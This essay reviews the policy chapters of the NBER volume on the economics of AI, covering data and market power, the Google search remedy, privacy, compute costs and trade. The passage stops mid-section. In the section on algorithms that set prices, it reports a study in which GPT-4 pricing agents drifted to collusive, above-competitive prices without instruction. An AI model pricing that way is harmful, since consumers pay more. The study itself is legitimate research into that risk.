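# Competition, privacy, trade and liability in the NBER volume The Economics of Artificial Intelligence

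## The volume, its policy chapters, and data as a source of market power

*The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) collects papers from the first conference on the economics of AI held by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organisation. The conference took place in Toronto on 13 and 14 September 2017. The *Introduction*, by the editors Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, reprints part of the invitation. It asked guests to imagine that leading economists had met in 1995, when the internet was about to transform industries, to plan their research. Thirty economists were invited to do the same for AI and set a research agenda for the next 20 years. Much of the volume is therefore informed speculation, as the editors intended.

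Part III, "Machine Learning and Regulation," is the volume's policy section and has five chapters. Hal Varian wrote about industrial organization, the study of how firms compete. Catherine Tucker and Ginger Zhe Jin wrote separate chapters on privacy, Avi Goldfarb and Daniel Trefler wrote one on trade, and Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo wrote one on liability for harm.

The chapters share an approach, though nobody sets it out as a doctrine. They treat AI as machine learning, a prediction technology that lowers the cost of using available information to fill in what is missing. They hold that a problem calls for policy when a market fails, for instance because one firm shuts out the rest or because a decision hurts people who took no part in it (an externality). They also weigh a remedy against the inventions it would discourage. The editors describe this balance in terms of adoption, since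 industry has no incentive to invest if there is too much regulation, and consumers will not trust the products if there is too little.

The editors acknowledge that this leaves out a good deal. Superintelligent machines are "not a focal aspect of any chapter", they write, though they think the economics of such machines is worth exploring whether the machines arrive soon or never. They refer readers interested in the regulation of truly intelligent machines to Manuel Trajtenberg, Patrick Francois, Austan Goolsbee and Tyler Cowen, who wrote for other parts of the volume.

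*Economic Policy for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the editors' synthesis, separates policies that affect how fast AI spreads from policies that shape the effects of its spread on jobs, inequality and competition. The distinctive policies in the first group concern privacy, trade and liability, while the second group covers labour and antitrust policies. A short version on the research site VoxEU states, "Much of economic policy for AI is simply economic policy." Competition is a good first test of this claim because antitrust law is old and the supposedly new element, data, is easy to identify.

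### Varian's case that data is an ordinary input

Varian was Google's chief economist when he wrote his chapter, and its conclusions suit Google's interests, but readers can still check each argument separately.

Varian (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization*, discusses the saying that data is the new oil. He agrees that both need refining, but notes that data, unlike oil, is non-rival, meaning that one party can use it without leaving less for others. European regulators were then debating who should own the data from self-driving cars, and Varian thought they should instead ask who should have access to it and what they may do with it. He gives the example of air crashes, where the airline, the insurer, the manufacturer, the pilots' union and the aviation authority all take part in the inquiry, and flying gets safer because so many parties learn from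 the same crash. An exclusive right to the data would prevent this shared learning and bring no benefit in return.

(The argument applies to search engines as well, which Varian does not mention. If a second user costs the first one nothing, then a company that keeps its query logs to itself is also limiting what people can do with them.)

Data has decreasing returns, like any other input to production. Varian illustrates this by plotting the accuracy of a system that sorts photographs of dogs by breed against the number of images in its training set, using a Stanford collection of 20,580 images of 120 breeds. Accuracy keeps rising as the training set grows, but by smaller and smaller amounts. He also cites the ImageNet competition, in which research teams built systems to recognise the contents of photographs. Error rates fell year after year while the training set stayed the same size,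 so the improvement must have come from better algorithms, hardware and expertise.

The ImageNet competition shows that large gains are possible without more data. But every team had the same images, so the results don't show what happens when one firm has a hundred times as many as its rival, which is the situation that worries antitrust authorities.

Finally, Varian objects to the phrase "data network effects", which lawyers and regulators had begun to use for a cycle in which a firm with more customers collects more data, improves its product, and wins more customers still. He accepts that this often happens but denies that it is a network effect. In a true network effect, a product's value to the next adopter depends on how many others have adopted it, as with a telephone. Varian calls the data cycle "learning by doing", which economists have studied since the 1960s. As a firm's cumulative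 output grows, its quality rises or its costs fall, by a rule of thumb of 10 to 25 percent for each doubling of that output. The difference matters to him because learning by doing takes intention and investment. A company can hold huge amounts of data and get nothing from it, and in his experience the missing resource is usually skilled people.

### Rare searches

Three chapters later, Goldfarb and Trefler use the term that Varian rejects. In *AI and International Trade* (2017), the conference version of their chapter, they accept that prediction improves only with the square root of the number of observations, so returns decrease. They still argue that data creates "direct network externalities", since more customers generate more data and more data attracts more customers.

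Goldfarb and Trefler's example is an old dispute between Google and Microsoft. Microsoft attributed the quality of Google's search results to scale, since Google saw more searches and could better predict what people wanted. Google replied that Microsoft had billions of searches too, and that the law of large numbers surely applies before the first billion. Goldfarb and Trefler cite a CNET article on Varian, who called the scale argument bogus. Microsoft answered that many queries are extremely rare, so a company may have billions of searches in total but only two or three for a particular phrase.

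Arithmetic shows why both companies could be right. Suppose 30 percent of the people who type a certain query click on a certain page, and a search engine estimates this rate from its logs. The standard error of the estimate, roughly its typical distance from the true rate, is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 / N, where N is the number of searches observed.

| Searches observed | Standard error | After quadrupling the data |
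|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0005 | 0.0002 (4 million searches) |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 (12 searches) |

Quadrupling the data halves the error in both rows, because error falls with the square root of the amount of data. In the first row the gain is worthless, because no user could notice it. In the second, the estimate improves from nearly useless to rough, and the engine would still benefit from much more data. It would need to show each page about 180 times to distinguish a 30 percent click rate from a 40 percent one at the usual threshold of two standard errors.

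So a search engine can have decreasing returns on each query and still hold a lasting advantage across all queries, provided that very many queries are rare and people choose their search engine by how it handles them. The argument depends most on the second condition, which Goldfarb and Trefler state only as an "if", and neither chapter has data on it. A smaller firm could reduce its disadvantage with a system that recognises differently worded queries as the same request and pools their clicks, which gives it more data to draw on for a rare wording.

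The dispute over the name seems less important. Varian distinguishes network effects, which come more or less automatically, from learning, which takes effort, but he immediately concedes that this "is not really true either", since people have written whole books about strategy in markets with network effects. The editors ask a more useful question in the VoxEU piece, which is whether a small early lead sets off a feedback loop that ends in a long-run advantage. A firm that must invest to exploit its data can still be in such a loop, as long as it earns enough from the lead to pay for the investment.

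### Opening a dominant firm's data to rivals

Varian does not discuss remedies, but Judith Chevalier, an economist at Yale, considers in her *Comment* on his chapter (Chevalier 2019) whether a court should break the loop, if it exists, by giving competitors the data. She looks to the essential facilities doctrine, which in the United States goes back at least to a 1912 case about a group of railroads that denied a rival the use of the only railway bridges at St. Louis. Under this doctrine, a firm with market power may have a duty to deal with its rivals if it controls something they need to compete and cannot practically duplicate. The law is unsettled on exactly when this duty arises. Europe had gone further with data. In 2014 the French competition authority made the energy company GDF Suez share a customer list with its competitors.

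Chevalier is wary of requiring firms to share data, partly because of the effect on innovation, which she expects to matter far more to consumers in high-technology markets than today's prices do. Firms have less reason to collect data if they know they will have to share it, but newcomers have less reason to invest in research if they know they will never get the data, and some of the best ideas may come from newcomers. In theory, the net effect could go either way.

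Her other reason is practical. Someone has to set the terms of a duty to deal, because the incumbent could otherwise offer terms that nobody would accept, and someone has to keep revising those terms as markets change. American courts have supervised the contracts of the music-licensing bodies ASCAP and BMI in this way, and have in effect become their regulators. "Essential facilities is not a quick fix," she concludes. She suggests looking at concentrations of data when companies merge, and perhaps having the public pay for and own some datasets.

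The US search case against Google is now the closest thing to a test of her argument. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly through contracts that made it the default search engine on browsers and phones. According to the California Lawyers Association's summary of the ruling, these contracts locked up the main channels of distribution and gave Google a "massive scale advantage". The consultancy FGS Global says the court found that the contracts denied rivals the user queries they needed to compete. On the facts of search, the court's view was much closer to those of Microsoft and of Goldfarb and Trefler than to Varian's.

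In September 2025 Mehta barred Google from exclusive contracts and ordered it to give "qualified competitors" certain data from its web index and its records of how users interact with results. Google does not have to share data about advertisements. It must also syndicate its results, which means supplying them for rivals to show as part of their own service. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) reports that Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He also refused to order a conditional sale of the Android operating system.

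This differs legally from the doctrine that Chevalier discussed. Google has to share data because it broke the law in other ways, and it gained part of that data through the violation, so her worry about punishing honest investment has less force here. Her worry about administration has a great deal of force. The court's second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), of 5 December, comes with a final judgment that runs for six years and sets up a Technical Committee. The committee advises on terms of trade, including how often Google must hand over user data, the licence templates, the cap on syndication and who counts as a qualified competitor.

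Part of the remedy's design also addresses rivals' incentives, which Chevalier did not dwell on. A company that can show Google's results has little reason to build its own search engine. According to the commentary collected in *Google Search Remedies*, the court therefore limited the syndication licence to five years, where the plaintiffs had asked for ten, and capped a rival's use of Google's results at 40 percent of its queries in the first year. The cap reflects the rare-search argument, since a rival is expected to save Google's results for the hard "long-tail" queries and learn to answer the rest itself.

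Critics on both sides doubt the remedy. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, says Google's index is at least ten times the size of its nearest rival's, and fears that the court narrowed the plaintiffs' proposals so much that they may not work. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asks in *Google avoids breakup but faces new data sharing requirements* how anyone can anonymise a mass of sensitive queries and keep them useful, and how the court will stop rivals from free-riding. It also regards generative AI as the biggest threat to Google's dominance. If it is right, the market may change before the remedy takes effect.

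The remedy has moved slowly. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked for a pause in data sharing and syndication, arguing that they could hurt advertisers and threaten users' privacy, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*. On 7 May Mehta turned the request down for the time being because both measures were "still months away". He wrote that nobody yet had a "concrete point of reference" for the harm they might do, in an order quoted in MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026), and the same was true of their benefits.

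In July the government asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026), and in October Google asked it to throw out the monopoly finding (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). They jointly requested a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Nine years after the Toronto conference, Chevalier's prediction about the burden of supervision has held up well, but there is still no evidence on whether a rival with Google's data would build a better search engine.

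### Algorithms that set prices

A market can lose competition when one firm dominates it or when several firms stop competing. Pricing software might cause the second without any agreement between people. The editors report that the subject was called "economist catnip" at the conference because it is fun to think about but unlikely to be of first-order importance.

Varian describes two petrol stations on opposite sides of a street. If one cuts its price by a penny, the other matches it at once, so the cut wins no customers and both stations earn less. Neither has any reason to cut, and prices stay high even though the owners have never spoken. He also recalls Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the early 1980s, in which computer programs played a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. A program that copied its opponent's last move won by a large margin, which suggested to Varian that artificial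 agents might learn to keep prices high.

Varian questioned how algorithms would arrive at collusion. Under the "folk theorem" of game theory, almost any outcome, including collusion, can be stable when the same players meet repeatedly. But the theorem does not provide an algorithm for finding the collusive outcome, and very simple algorithms provably cannot find all the stable ones. Varian knew of auction-like mechanisms that come close to a monopolist's result, but of none that do so for a handful of competing sellers.

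Pricing software spread through German petrol stations around the middle of 2017, just before the volume's conference in Toronto. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had detailed price records for these stations but no list of which ones had bought the software. They inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price and how fast it responded to a rival. Because stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, they used adoption across a station's whole brand to predict its own. Margins rose by about 9 percent after adoption, but only at stations with a competitor nearby. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted, but rose by 28 percent when both did.

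Better demand forecasting alone can't easily explain this pattern, since it should also help a station with no competitors. The rise also took about a year to appear, as one would expect if the algorithms had to learn. The main weakness of this evidence is that adoption is inferred.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, built a simulated market, so they could observe everything in it. Copies of GPT-4, then a leading language model, set prices for two firms selling similar products. In each round, a model read the recent prices and profits along with its own notes, wrote a plan and set a price. The instructions asked for long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The researchers tested two wordings of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each. In the basic version of this market, with a unit cost of 1, ordinary competition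 leads to a price of about 1.47 and a monopolist would charge about 1.92. The models settled above the competitive price under both wordings. Prices were higher under the wording that left out a reminder that undercutting a rival brings in more sales, and the models' written plans under that wording showed more concern about price wars.

The experiment used two identical sellers facing steady demand, which is much simpler than a real market, and it does not show how common such behaviour is. It does answer Varian's doubt about mechanism, at least by showing that a general-purpose model can arrive at high prices without anyone designing it to. This is awkward for antitrust law, which in the United States targets agreements between competitors, because here there may be no agreement.

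### The price of computing power

Varian's relaxed view of competition in AI also rests on the premise that everything besides data and skill is cheap. Algorithms were free, and cloud companies rented out hardware by the hour, which turned the data centre from a fixed cost into a variable one that a small firm could pay as it grew. The large providers all charged about a tenth of a cent to recognise an image, and Varian thought they were heading towards outright price-cutting. He expected hardware to show at least constant returns to scale, since one can always add another rack or build another data centre. He thought lock-in would not be a problem for small and medium-sized applications but might be for large customised ones.

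Much of this still describes the business of a firm that only wants to use a trained model, but not the business of making one. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of hardware and energy for the final training run of the most advanced models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost rises about 460-fold in seven years. They projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

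In Varian's terms, a training run is a fixed cost, because software is expensive to produce and cheap to reproduce. When that cost is high, only large firms can compete. Constant returns in hardware do not help smaller firms, because a company cannot serve a tenth of the market with a tenth of a frontier model.

The supply of rented computing also looks less competitive. The UK Competition and Markets Authority found in the final decision of its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 percent of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that technical obstacles and charges for moving data out made it hard for customers to switch. Varian had treated data as the input people would fight over and computing as the one anyone could rent. A newcomer building the most advanced models must now spend a very large sum on computing before it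 can find out whether its data is good enough.

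## Tucker and Jin on privacy

Much of the data that firms compete for describes people, and the volume's two privacy chapters examine how well a market protects them. Tucker (2019) begins *Privacy, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence* with the way economists usually model privacy. In these models, people value privacy only because they foresee what a firm will do with their data, such as charge them more or bother them with sales calls. In a well-known version of this view, Varian wrote in 1996 that he didn't mind who had his telephone number "as long as they don't call me during dinner". The consumer compares what she gets for her data with the harm it will do her later. The model has one person, one firm and one foreseeable use. If it were accurate, policy would need to do little more than make sure that people had the facts.

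Economists had reasons to doubt this model before AI. A 2008 estimate found that a person would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policies she encountered online. People also seem to dislike data collection itself. When they learned that the US National Security Agency was gathering search queries, they changed what they searched for, even on topics that were embarrassing but of no interest to the agency.

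Tucker argues that AI adds three privacy problems, which she illustrates with an app that photographs your parked car so that you can find it. The photograph may outlive you (persistence). In ten years a health insurer may use your parking habits to set your premium (repurposing). The photograph may also show strangers, whom face recognition can identify although they never chose to share anything (a data spillover).

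### How long data stays useful

Storage is cheap enough for firms to keep data indefinitely, but people's willingness to share it changes. In earlier work with Goldfarb, Tucker found that people across generations become more reluctant to disclose information as they age. Someone who agrees to share data at twenty might well refuse at forty, when firms can still use what was shared earlier. The usual model does not account for this because in it firms use data almost as soon as people share it.

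Old data does less harm if it no longer predicts anything. In *Search Engines and Data Retention*, Chiou and Tucker (2017) tested whether search engines' old data still has predictive value. In April 2008 a European advisory group on data protection asked search engines to keep their logs for less time. Yahoo cut its retention period from 13 months to 3 that December, and Microsoft's Bing cut its period from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. Google did not change its policy. The researchers used traffic records for British internet users to count how often people left a search engine for another search page, since someone who has to search again probably didn't find what she wanted. They compared the engine that had cut its retention period with the other engines over the same weeks.

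On average, a search site received 0.85 percent of an engine's outgoing clicks. In the two-month comparison, this share fell by 0.05 percentage points after Bing's change and by 0.01 after Yahoo's, but neither change was statistically different from zero. The Bing estimate is fairly precise, since its margin of error excludes a rise of more than about 0.03 points. The Yahoo estimate is much less precise, and its margin of error includes a rise of up to 0.22 points, about a quarter of the average share.

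These changes mostly removed details that tied a search to a person, such as the internet address. An engine could do that and still keep the searches themselves, so the result has little bearing on the dispute about rare searches, which turns on how often anyone at all has typed a phrase. It is better evidence about privacy. Long search histories can identify people even without their names, as AOL discovered when it released a set of logs and reporters traced one user to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. Yahoo and Bing broke up such histories sooner without visibly worse results. (Yahoo went from 3 months to 18 in 2011, longer than it had kept data before the cut, saying it needed more data to personalise its services. The researchers found no measurable improvement in search after that either.)

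Genetic data is at the other extreme, because a person's genome, unlike her browsing, is almost exactly the same at forty as it was at twenty.

### Guessing a user's ethnicity

Repurposing data also undermines the model, because people can't weigh the consequences of a use that nobody has thought of yet. Tucker cites a 2013 finding that people who "liked" curly fries on Facebook tended to be more intelligent. An employer could in principle use this to screen applicants, who could not have foreseen it when they clicked "like".

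Her own evidence concerns advertising. Facebook did not collect data on race, but from 2016 to 2020 it let American advertisers target three "ethnic affinity" groups (Phan and Wark 2021, *What personalisation can do for you!*). It inferred the groups from what people did on the site. Tucker and Amalia Miller advertised a programme leading to federal jobs to each group and to people Facebook had placed in none of them. After a week, they compared the number of people reached in each county with the census. In states that had allowed slavery, or had later restricted Black people's right to vote, the algorithm classed more people as African American than the census would predict. It did not do this for Hispanic or Asian Americans.

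Tucker attributed the pattern to income. Poorer people are more likely to use social media to talk about music and celebrities, which the algorithm used as signs of ethnicity, while richer people talk more about politics and news. Black Americans are more likely to be poor in states with a history of discrimination, so more of them posted about the topics that the algorithm used.

In the later version, *Algorithmic Bias and Historical Injustice*, Matthew, Miller and Tucker (2024) report the same pattern but describe it differently. The algorithm was better at identifying Black users in former slave states because their engagement with cultural content differed more from other people's there. The apparent over-counting in the South was at least partly under-counting elsewhere. This weakens the case as an example of error, but not as an example of repurposing, since people who follow a singer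 still don't expect to disclose their own ethnicity by doing so.

Banning a targeting category does not necessarily end the targeting. *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity* found that in January 2021, after Facebook had removed the affinity groups, advertisers could still choose similar-sounding interests such as "African-American Culture".

### A job advertisement that fewer women saw

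Tucker's third study, with Anja Lambrecht, followed an advertisement for careers in science and technology. The advertiser wanted it to reach men and women equally, but fewer women saw it. Tucker rejects the obvious explanations. There were enough women to show it to, and women who saw it were more likely than men to click. Data from 190 countries showed no link between the gap and the status of women, so the algorithm had not picked up local prejudice.

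The cause was the higher price of showing advertisements to women. Other advertisers pay more to reach women, especially young ones, because women control much of household spending. If showing the advertisement costs 1.2 cents for a woman and 1 cent for a man, an algorithm that tries to get the most views for the money will show it mostly to men, even if nobody has told it to prefer them. The published paper, *Algorithmic Bias?*, calls this crowding out and reports it on other large advertising platforms too.

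Tucker doubts that this is a privacy problem. No firm used a woman's data to conclude that she was unsuited to science, and keeping more of her data secret would not have helped her much, because the price depended on what other advertisers would pay. She suggests that existing discrimination law may suit the case better. A privacy rule could still help, since the price gap would shrink if no advertiser could target women. But such a rule would limit what a whole market may do with data, rather than rely on individual consent.

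### Jin on harm that nobody can trace

Jin (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Consumer Privacy*, focuses more on firms than on consumers' choices. Her main worry is that firms "are not fully accountable for the risk they bring". A company that collects data keeps most of the benefit from using or selling it. If the data leaks, most of the damage falls on the consumer, who may have given the same details to hundreds of companies and cannot tell which one lost them. Firms therefore collect too much data and protect it too little. They also have reason to promise strict privacy at the time of sale and quietly abandon the promise afterwards. AI worsens these problems by making data more valuable to hold.

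To make firms accountable, someone would have to observe what they do with data, measure the harm, and trace it to its cause. Jin gives a good example of how hard the tracing is. In 2015 criminals got into about 100,000 accounts at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, by passing an identity check that asked for facts such as a Social Security number and date of birth. They had probably obtained these facts from earlier breaches or on the black market. Whoever first lost the data paid nothing for the break-in at the tax authority.

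Even when the source is clear, the firm may bear little of the cost. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems several times in 2008 and 2009, affecting more than 619,000 customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged over $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, but its settlement with Wyndham required no payment. One survey put the average cost of an incident to the firm at $3.62 million, while another study put the cost of a typical case at under $200,000, or about 0.4 percent of the firm's annual revenue.

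Jin writes that "we do not know much" about how well the American market was coping. People told pollsters they were worried about privacy and then gave away personal data for a pizza. Only 11 percent stopped dealing with a company after a breach. People may discount the future heavily, or they may not expect to be victims. They may also think their data has already leaked, so that sharing it with one more company adds little risk. This last explanation is quite rational, and if it is right, people's willingness to share data is weak evidence of how much they value privacy.

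Firms responded to pressure when customers could see what was at stake. Facebook made posts by new users visible only to friends by default, and Apple and Google let users refuse an app access to the camera. Security is harder for customers to see, and competition may even have weakened it. A study of 75 websites found weaker password rules at some of the largest and most attacked sites, whose operators did not want to put users off. Federal law covered particular sectors such as medicine and banking, and elsewhere the FTC mostly held firms to the privacy promises they had chosen to make. State laws requiring firms to disclose breaches cut identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent.

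Jin does not settle on a remedy. A government can tell restaurants how cold to keep food because it knows what is safe, but she doubts that politicians can judge whether two-step login is better than a twenty-character password. Notices don't work if people don't read them, and industries rarely regulate themselves without a threat from government. Giving people rights over their data, as Europe does, leaves open who owns the data that a driver, a carmaker and a navigation service produce together. Lawsuits have the same problem with proof.

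### The sale of 23andMe

Tucker's example of data that lasts was the genetic data held by the testing company 23andMe, which covered more than 1.2 million people when she wrote. When the company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, it had about 15 million customers, and their data was a large part of what it had to sell. The drug company Regeneron won an auction in May with a bid of $256 million. A non-profit led by 23andMe co-founder Anne Wojcicki then offered $305 million, or roughly $20 a customer, and the court approved that sale in June.

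All three of Tucker's problems arise in the 23andMe bankruptcy. Many customers had bought a test years earlier out of curiosity about their ancestry. The results were just as informative in 2025, and a drug company was now interested in the same data. A 2023 hack had already shown how large the spillovers could be. The hackers used stolen passwords to enter about 14,000 accounts, and a feature that matched customers with their genetic relatives gave them access to information about 6.9 million people, or nearly 500 per account. About 1.9 million customers asked 23andMe to delete their data after the bankruptcy filing, but any data from their relatives still reveals information about them.

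Jin's account explains better why customers had so little protection from the company itself. Its privacy policy allowed it to transfer personal data in a bankruptcy, so it could do so without breaking a promise. A firm that is about to disappear also has no reputation to protect. The federal law on medical privacy did not cover the company, because it sold tests directly to consumers. And if an insurer turns someone down in 2040, she will struggle to prove that the reason was a test her brother took in 2014.

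Both bidders said they would keep to the existing privacy policy. The buyer also promised customers two years of free identity-theft monitoring, which is short given that the data lasts a lifetime. The sale may turn out to be harmless, but the pressure for safeguards came largely from public officials, including those of 27 states and the District of Columbia, which sued to stop a sale without customers' explicit consent. Customers themselves could do little except ask for their data to be deleted.

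### When other people's data sets the price

Tucker asked what could make people take account of how their data affects others. The best-known formal treatment is *Too Much Data* (2022), by Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar. In their model, a platform offers people money for data about a personal trait. They measure what the platform learns about someone by how much the data reduces its average squared error in guessing that person's trait. People's traits are correlated, so the platform learns something about you when others sell their data.

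You can only sell the platform information it does not already have. The lowest price you will accept is therefore the value you put on each unit of privacy, multiplied by the extra information your data reveals. As other people sell more of their data, yours reveals less new information, and the price falls.

In an example with two people, Ann and Ben, each person's trait has a variance of 1, and each person's data measures that trait with an error that also has a variance of 1. The platform values a unit of information at 1. Ann values a unit of her privacy at 0.5, and Ben values a unit of his at 2.

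| | Traits unrelated | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned about Ben if only Ann sells | 0 | 0.41 |
| Extra learned about Ben if he sells too | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Lowest price Ben accepts | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Who sells | Ann | Ann and Ben |
| Total gain to all three | 0.25 | −0.31 |

When Ann's and Ben's traits are unrelated, the market works. Ann sells her data, and Ben keeps his privacy because he values it more than the platform values his data. When their traits are closely related, Ann's data reveals much of what Ben wanted to hide, and he sells the rest cheaply. The platform gains from buying his data partly because this lowers the price it pays Ann. All three act voluntarily and with full information, yet they would be better off in total without the market.

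The paper's main result is that data markets can produce too much sharing at prices that are too low, and that in some cases closing them would raise welfare. The result depends on there being someone like Ben, who values privacy more than the platform values his data and whose traits are correlated with those of people who will sell. Without such people, the market can be efficient. The model leaves out the benefits a person may get from other people's data. Jin mentions the opposite case, in which data on an infectious disease helps everyone, but each collector may gather too little of it because it cannot capture the benefit.

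In *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?*, Kasy applies the same logic to differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that one person's data makes almost no difference to the result. Jin's concern was that firms choose how much noise to add, and researchers had found that Apple added too little, which Apple disputed. Kasy's objection applies even if the technique works perfectly. In his hypothetical example, job applicants can safely disclose whether they plan to have children, because nobody can learn an individual's answer. But once they all do so, an employer can learn which public facts go with which answers, predict each new applicant's plans, and turn away likely parents. The applicants would have been better off if they had all refused to answer, even though answering was safe for each of them individually.

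Kasy would let the people whom the data describes decide together how others may use it, for instance through a randomly chosen panel with binding powers. He does not say how such a panel would work for a database that covers several countries, or what would happen to a minority it outvotes. But he is right that a consent form cannot deal with the problem, because signing it also affects other people.

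Language models have made this kind of inference easy. Tucker (2023), in *The Economics of Privacy*, predicted that people would come to worry more about what algorithms infer from data than about the transfer of data, and noted that most privacy laws do not mention algorithms. That year, Robin Staab and colleagues reported in *Beyond Memorization* that GPT-4 could infer facts such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments. Its first guess was right about 85 percent of the time.

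Chatbots also keep what people tell them. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others. The order's main requirement ended that September. The order is a clear example of Tucker's first two problems, because users who deleted their chats could hardly have expected a newspaper's lawsuit to preserve them. In August 2025 Anthropic, which had not trained its models on consumers' chats by default, began asking users for permission to do so. It extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. Users could refuse, but the change shows why Jin was reluctant to treat a privacy policy as a lasting commitment.

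### Acquisti's objection

Tucker and Jin both widen the economic model of privacy. In *The Economics of Privacy at a Crossroads*, Acquisti (2024) argues that the field began with too narrow an idea of privacy. He traces this idea to Richard Posner, who around 1980 treated privacy as the concealment of information and concluded that it made markets less efficient. Acquisti prefers the view of the psychologist Irwin Altman, for whom privacy means managing the boundary between oneself and others. On this view, people exercise privacy when they tell a friend a secret, and the friend violates it by repeating the secret.

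The definition affects how one reads the evidence. One study, titled "Privacy at What Cost?", found that some HIV patients refused electronic records that would have let clinics trace them and keep them in treatment. Acquisti thinks these patients had too little privacy. More of them might have agreed to the records if they had trusted the clinic to use the information only for treatment.

Acquisti also objects to what economists choose to measure. They have often studied what privacy rules cost firms, because those costs appear quickly in company data. The harms from lost privacy are more scattered. Some are tiny and constant, like the time web pages spend loading trackers. Others are rare and severe. In 2017 Mississippi prosecutors charged a woman with murder after a failed pregnancy, relying heavily on her search history, and she spent time in jail before they dropped the case. No single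 figure covers both kinds of harm, and Acquisti fears that policymakers will treat what economists cannot count as if it did not exist. Gilman and Wagman (2023), in *The Law and Economics of Privacy*, come close to this reasoning. They find growing evidence of costs and only slight evidence of benefits, and advise caution about general privacy laws, though they add that researchers have understudied the benefits.

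In *The Economics of Privacy*, the introduction to the book that contains Acquisti's chapter, Goldfarb and Tucker reply that his core point matches one of Tucker's, that the field needs more research on benefits. Tucker had called the shortage of such research "surprising" and suggested studying, for example, data about disabilities that could deprive people of jobs they would do well, or advertisements aimed at addicts. Economists do find benefits when they look for them. Acquisti himself cites a study, co-written by Tucker, which found that privacy protection can increase demand for COVID-19 vaccines. This evidence suggests that the shortage is due more to the questions economists choose than to their method.

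That is a good answer to the complaint about measurement, but it does not address Acquisti's other concern, about rights. In its 1980 privacy guidelines, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, described violations of privacy as violations of fundamental human rights. In the 2013 revision, it called privacy a "fundamental value" instead. Values can be traded off against each other, which economists know how to do. But people who consider privacy a right do not think they should have to show a loss before anyone respects it.

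## Goldfarb and Trefler on international trade

A country that protects privacy strictly may lose AI business to countries that don't. In the published version of their chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and International Trade* (2018), Goldfarb and Trefler treat this as part of the larger question of when a government should favour its own AI industry.

Goldfarb and Trefler were not persuaded by the many people who cited China in 2017 as evidence that favouring domestic industry works. China's share of authors at a major AI conference had risen from 10 percent in 2012 to 23 percent, while the American share had fallen from 41 percent to 34 percent. China had also restricted Google while its own search engine, Baidu, grew. But Goldfarb and Trefler note that China's state-owned enterprises had performed badly and that its AI successes were private companies. They look instead for industry features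 that would make intervention worthwhile, starting from a model with none of them.

### When a subsidy can pay

In this first model, a country has two industries, search engines and clothing. Production workers can move between the two, but AI scientists can work only in search, and nobody can emigrate. A country with more scientists has a larger search industry and exports more search services. The model has no market failures, so there is no simple case against free trade. If the government shuts out a foreign search engine, the country's scientists gain, but its production workers and consumers may lose.

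Goldfarb and Trefler then let scientists differ in quality, which allows some firms to earn profits. A firm with a better chief scientist attracts a larger share of users, so it earns more from each extra effort to sell advertising. A government can then use tariffs or subsidies to shift some of these profits from foreign firms to its own, which economists call strategic trade policy. But if firms can enter freely, subsidies for scientists or start-ups draw in new firms until the extra profits are gone, and the money only funds duplicated effort.

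Economies of scale in data can keep newcomers out. In the third model, a firm's share of users rises at an increasing rate with the quality of its scientist, and a few very profitable firms take most of the world market. In this model, China gains if it subsidises Baidu or excludes Google, and the United States may or may not lose in absolute terms. Goldfarb and Trefler compare this to the market for large passenger jets in the 1980s, which had room for only two makers. Europe subsidised Airbus and eventually forced McDonnell Douglas out. The subsidies were enormous but "may nevertheless have been valuable for EU taxpayers".

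Goldfarb and Trefler admit that the increasing rate is an ad hoc assumption. It is also hard to reconcile with their point that predictions improve only with the square root of the data, unless a small difference in quality attracts many users. Google and Microsoft disagreed about whether it does.

The argument also requires knowledge to stay in the country that produces it. If everything Canadian scientists discover passes freely to the United States and China, a Canadian subsidy helps the whole world and gives Canada no particular advantage.

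### How far knowledge travels

A standard formula from trade theory makes this condition precise:

q = Q^a F(L, K)

Here q is one firm's output, L its labour and K its capital. F is what that labour and capital would produce by themselves, with constant returns, so doubling both doubles the result. Q is the output of the whole industry, and a is a number between 0 and 1. A firm in a larger industry therefore gets more from the same workers and machines, for instance because it learns from nearby firms.

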